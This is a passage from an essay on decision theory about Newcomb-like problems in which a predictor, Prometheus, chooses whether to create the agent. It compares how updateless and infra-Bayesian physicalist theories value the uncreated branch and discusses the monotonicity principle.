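where *g* is the payoff of each course of events. The first part keeps only the possibilities in *L*, without scaling their probabilities back up to 1. The second part works out what the excluded possibilities were worth and adds this to the fixed sum.

Suppose Prometheus is right 90% of the time, and treat "I exist" as the observation. Before that observation, *λ* is 1 and *b* is 0. After the update, a one-boxer's value is 990, which is 0.9 × 1,100 plus a fixed sum of 0.1 × 0. A two-boxer's value is 120, which is 0.1 × 1,200 plus a fixed sum of 0.9 × 0. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* then rescales all policies by the same amount, because rescaling them separately would change their ranking. Dividing both values by 0.9 gives 1,100 and about 133. A Bayesian who updates on her existence instead divides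 each value by that policy's own probability of creation, and gets 1,100 and 1,200.

So an agent can take account of the fact that she exists and still rank the policies as she would have beforehand. The post proves that this agreement between earlier and later rankings holds in general. The proof answers the suspicion that UDT's refusal to update is incoherent, but it doesn't answer ArisKatsaris, who knows that he exists and sees no reason to agree with a ranking that nobody held before Prometheus made him.

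The fixed sum also requires a value for the uncreated branch. Any number will work, such as 0 or the 1,100 for an equally happy replacement, but if Broome is right and the agent cares only about what is better for her, no number can be assigned. The branch is also awkward to represent, because these theories describe a course of events as a sequence of the agent's acts and observations, and it contains neither. To include it, we have to invent an observation of not existing, which nobody could make.

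### Worlds that run computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel have the agent's hypotheses describe the physical world together with the results of computations, rather than what she will observe. A mathematical construction called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out. The agent looks for herself among those computations and values a world according to which computations run in it.

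The theory relies on the agent being uncertain in advance what programs return. If she already knew every result, she couldn't tell a universe that had computed 6288 + 1048 from one that merely existed, since both would be consistent with the answer. She also treats her own program's output as open, without assigning it probabilities, and considers each policy in turn instead of supposing that a function with a known output returns something else.

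This seems to remove the lockout for an infallible Prometheus who runs the agent's program. Under the earlier version of the theory, only a living agent could contradict his prediction. On the physicalist view, her program runs when he makes the prediction, whether or not he later builds her a body. If her policy is to take one box, a run that returns "both" conflicts with it immediately, so Murphy can no longer choose that case. This makes one-boxing worth more than two-boxing, without assuming a trembling hand or an infinitely small chance. If he only checks a gene, her program doesn't run and the conflict doesn't arise. If he proves a theorem about her program, whether the conflict arises depends on whether the bridge transform counts the proof as running it.

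Valuing worlds in this way also gives the uncreated branch a value even if nobody in it is better or worse off. The agent compares a universe that runs the computations of her life with one that doesn't, so she doesn't have to compare her life with her own non-existence. This suits someone who, like HonoreDB, prefers a world that contains her. It doesn't cover a selfish agent who cares only about how things go from her own point of view.

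The value isn't entirely up to her, though, because under the theory's monotonicity principle, running more computations never makes a world worse. Prometheus reasons about a blueprint whether or not he accepts it, and accepting it adds a life. Unless rejecting the blueprint makes room for something else, the world in which he accepts it must therefore be at least as good, however miserable the life. With Prometheus right 90% of the time, taking both boxes was the better policy only for an agent whose existence was worth less than −87.50, and the principle rules out such an agent. Under the same principle, the cruel creator's victim can't prefer that he never make her.

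In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of its authors calls the apparent conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and says every known way to resolve it requires accepting something philosophically strange. The conflict is especially severe for agents whose existence depends on their policy. Many people think some lives are so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them, and an agent who expects such a life has good reason to want a policy that stops her creator from making her.
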